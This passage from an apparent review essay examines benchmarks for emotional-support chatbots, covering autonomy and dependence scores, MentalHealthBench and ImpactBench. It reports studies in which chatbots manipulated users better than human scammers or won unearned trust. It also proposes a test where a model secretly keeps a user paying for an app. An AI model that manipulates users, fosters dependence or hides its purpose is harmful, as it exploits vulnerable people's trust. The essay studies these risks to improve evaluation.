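Suppose she freely asks whether to retake the exam, and the model bases its answer on her wish to do investigative reporting. If she then follows the answer without questioning it, her autonomy score for that decision is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The remaining limit is on the change in how connected she feels to other people since she began using the system.

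Wang and colleagues judge a user's progress by comparing her abilities with the level expected from her earlier abilities and the stress she has faced since. If people in Xiaoyue's position usually score 50 on some measure of coping and she scores 56, she is doing 6 points better than expected. Without this adjustment, a model would look harmful whenever its users had a terrible month. Calculating the expected level would require data from many people over long periods, which nobody has yet collected for these systems.

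Wang and colleagues' proposal also covers cases where a company replaces or shuts down a model that people have grown attached to. They cite evidence that advance warning reduces the resulting distress. None of the simulated conversations in EMPA, SAGE, ETrajEval or EIBench involves losing the chatbot itself.

No one has tested the proposal as a whole. Wang and colleagues predict that a model trained to strengthen coping would provide as much immediate relief as one trained only to comfort, or slightly less, but they haven't trained either. As evidence for the comfort trap, they cite the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer models made people more attached without improving their health. But that trial doesn't show that comfort erodes people's abilities, the more worrying part of the trap.

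The target may also not reflect the user's own values. Xiaoyue might reasonably prefer a chatbot to friends who keep asking about her scores, and a dependence of 0.6 could be an improvement for someone who previously had nobody to talk to. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and say that dependence can be interpreted only alongside the user's abilities and her access to other people, and that users should be able to adjust the limits. But someone who already depends heavily on a chatbot might set a limit that allows that dependence to continue.

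OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a simpler test, a benchmark for emotional reliance, after more than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI update ChatGPT. The company says the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. Those figures describe ChatGPT's replies, and showing whether people came to rely on it less would also require data on users.

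### Standards written by clinicians

A developer deciding next week whether to release a model can't wait months to see how users fare, but clinicians can provide a faster standard by describing what a good response looks like. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark of this kind in September, built with more than 80 licensed experts. It has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026).

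MentalHealthBench covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting a relative, as well as emergencies. OpenAI lists respect for people's agency among the things such conversations require. Most earlier evaluations were narrower and concentrated on crises. In August 2026, for example, the research organisation Transluce tested 77 versions of AI systems with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. Such tests are important, but they provide little evidence about how models respond to someone like Xiaoyue, who is unhappy but not in danger.

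How well models do depends on what clinicians choose to test. In *K-Bench* (2026), current models can do "remarkably well" at recognising signs of suicidality, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse that emerge gradually over as many as 20 turns. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical psychologists to test therapy conversations, and all 12 models averaged below 4 out of 6. The models did worse in longer conversations and with more severe symptoms. Models probably improved in the ten months between the benchmarks, but recognising danger is also a narrower task than conducting good therapy.

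Clinicians are useful judges partly because they notice things that ordinary raters miss, such as the endorsements in the study by Chi and colleagues. But a clinician's criterion is a prediction about what will help, which may be wrong for a particular person. A suggestion to see a therapist would satisfy many clinical standards and would probably irritate Xiaoyue. Clinicians from different traditions also disagree. An emotion-focused therapist may lead a client towards a painful feeling that another therapist would first try to calm. A single set of weighted criteria has to favour one approach or give credit to both.

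### Behaviour that experts link to flourishing

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026), uses a much wider idea of what is good for people. Its 809 metrics, assembled from 26 benchmarks, cover users' psychological, physical and social lives. Each metric describes an observable behaviour and classifies it as beneficial or harmful. For example, helping a student reason towards a solution counts as beneficial.

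Ten models took part in 48,540 conversations with simulated users, six per metric for each model, and a judge model checked for the behaviours. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful, so a developer who measured only helpful behaviour would miss most of the difference between models.

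Emotional support was one of the models' strengths, but they were commonly weak at supporting users' learning and agency. On learning and skill development, they showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%. Wang and colleagues worry about this combination because people could find it hard to give up a model that comforts them well and does their thinking for them.

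ImpactBench doesn't measure impact directly, because its users are simulated and the link between a model's behaviour and a person's flourishing comes from earlier research and expert judgment. The researchers also built the conversations from scenarios instead of sampling everyday use, so the 47% result for undesirable behaviour doesn't mean that 47% of ordinary conversations do harm. Experts agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The models' rankings changed with the weights on different metrics, so someone who cares most about companionship could reasonably choose a different model from someone who cares most about learning.

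### Is skill at steering also skill at manipulation?

The abilities that help a model support Xiaoyue would also help a fraudster take her savings. Both the model and the fraudster have to work out what she hasn't said, earn her trust and choose the right moment to suggest something. In *Dynamic Cognitive Planning for Cognitive-Functional Dialogue*, Liu, Yang and colleagues group emotional support with persuasion, and define the whole group by its aim of guiding a person's state "toward a predetermined one".

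Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a scammer builds a relationship before asking the victim to invest. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. A pleasant manner can also win a chatbot unearned trust when there is no scam. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, including when its information was wrong.

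Some benchmarks may make this worse by treating a user's wariness as an obstacle. A model does well in EMPA by getting through to guarded users, and in EIBench's charm scenes by making a reserved roommate less guarded. But some people have good reasons to distrust a stranger who seems to understand them perfectly, and a model gets no credit on EIBench's relationship scale for leaving that distrust alone.

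Defenders of emotional steering can reply that therapists do it routinely. On this account, a therapist and a scammer may use the same skill, but the therapist's client has agreed to the process and the client's goals direct it. The therapist can also explain what she is doing without ruining the effect, while the scammer pursues his own profit, has to hide his purpose, and has no consent to what he is really doing.

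These conditions are harder to meet with a chatbot than with a therapist. Someone who opens an app at midnight to complain about work hasn't obviously agreed to let anyone change how she feels about it. The company behind the app may also want her to keep chatting longer than is good for her, and she can't easily tell from a warm reply whether this goal has influenced the model.

The existing benchmarks cover the user's goals better than the other two conditions. SAGE's hidden intentions and EMPA's ranked needs represent what the user wants, so a model that pursued something else should lose points. But the benchmark designers wrote those goals, which include being told that nothing was the user's fault. Neither score measures whether the user agreed to be influenced or knew what the model was trying to do. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* comes closer to measuring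 this, with metrics for autonomy, meaningful choice and dependence on AI. Since the users are simulated, these metrics can show that a model behaved respectfully but not that a real person consented.

The autonomy measure proposed by Wang and colleagues covers free choice and the user's goals, but not whether the chatbot is open about its purpose. For example, someone might ask an apparently friendly chatbot run by scammers for investment advice, explain that she wants to save for a house, and think the offer over before sending the money. From the transcript, she would seem to have chosen freely, followed her own goals and assessed the advice, so her autonomy score would be 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 even though she had been scammed. A fourth factor, recording whether she knew the chatbot's real purpose, would reduce the score to zero.

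Researchers could test whether a benchmark distinguishes support from manipulation by giving the same model two sets of instructions. In one, its goal would be to help Xiaoyue decide about her exam. In the other, its goal would be to secretly keep her paying for a study app while making her feel as good as possible. If both versions earned similar scores, the benchmark would be measuring influence regardless of whom it serves. To test openness, researchers could show real users the model's instructions after a conversation and ask whether they would have agreed to the conversation had they seen them first, since even users who left in a better mood might say no.
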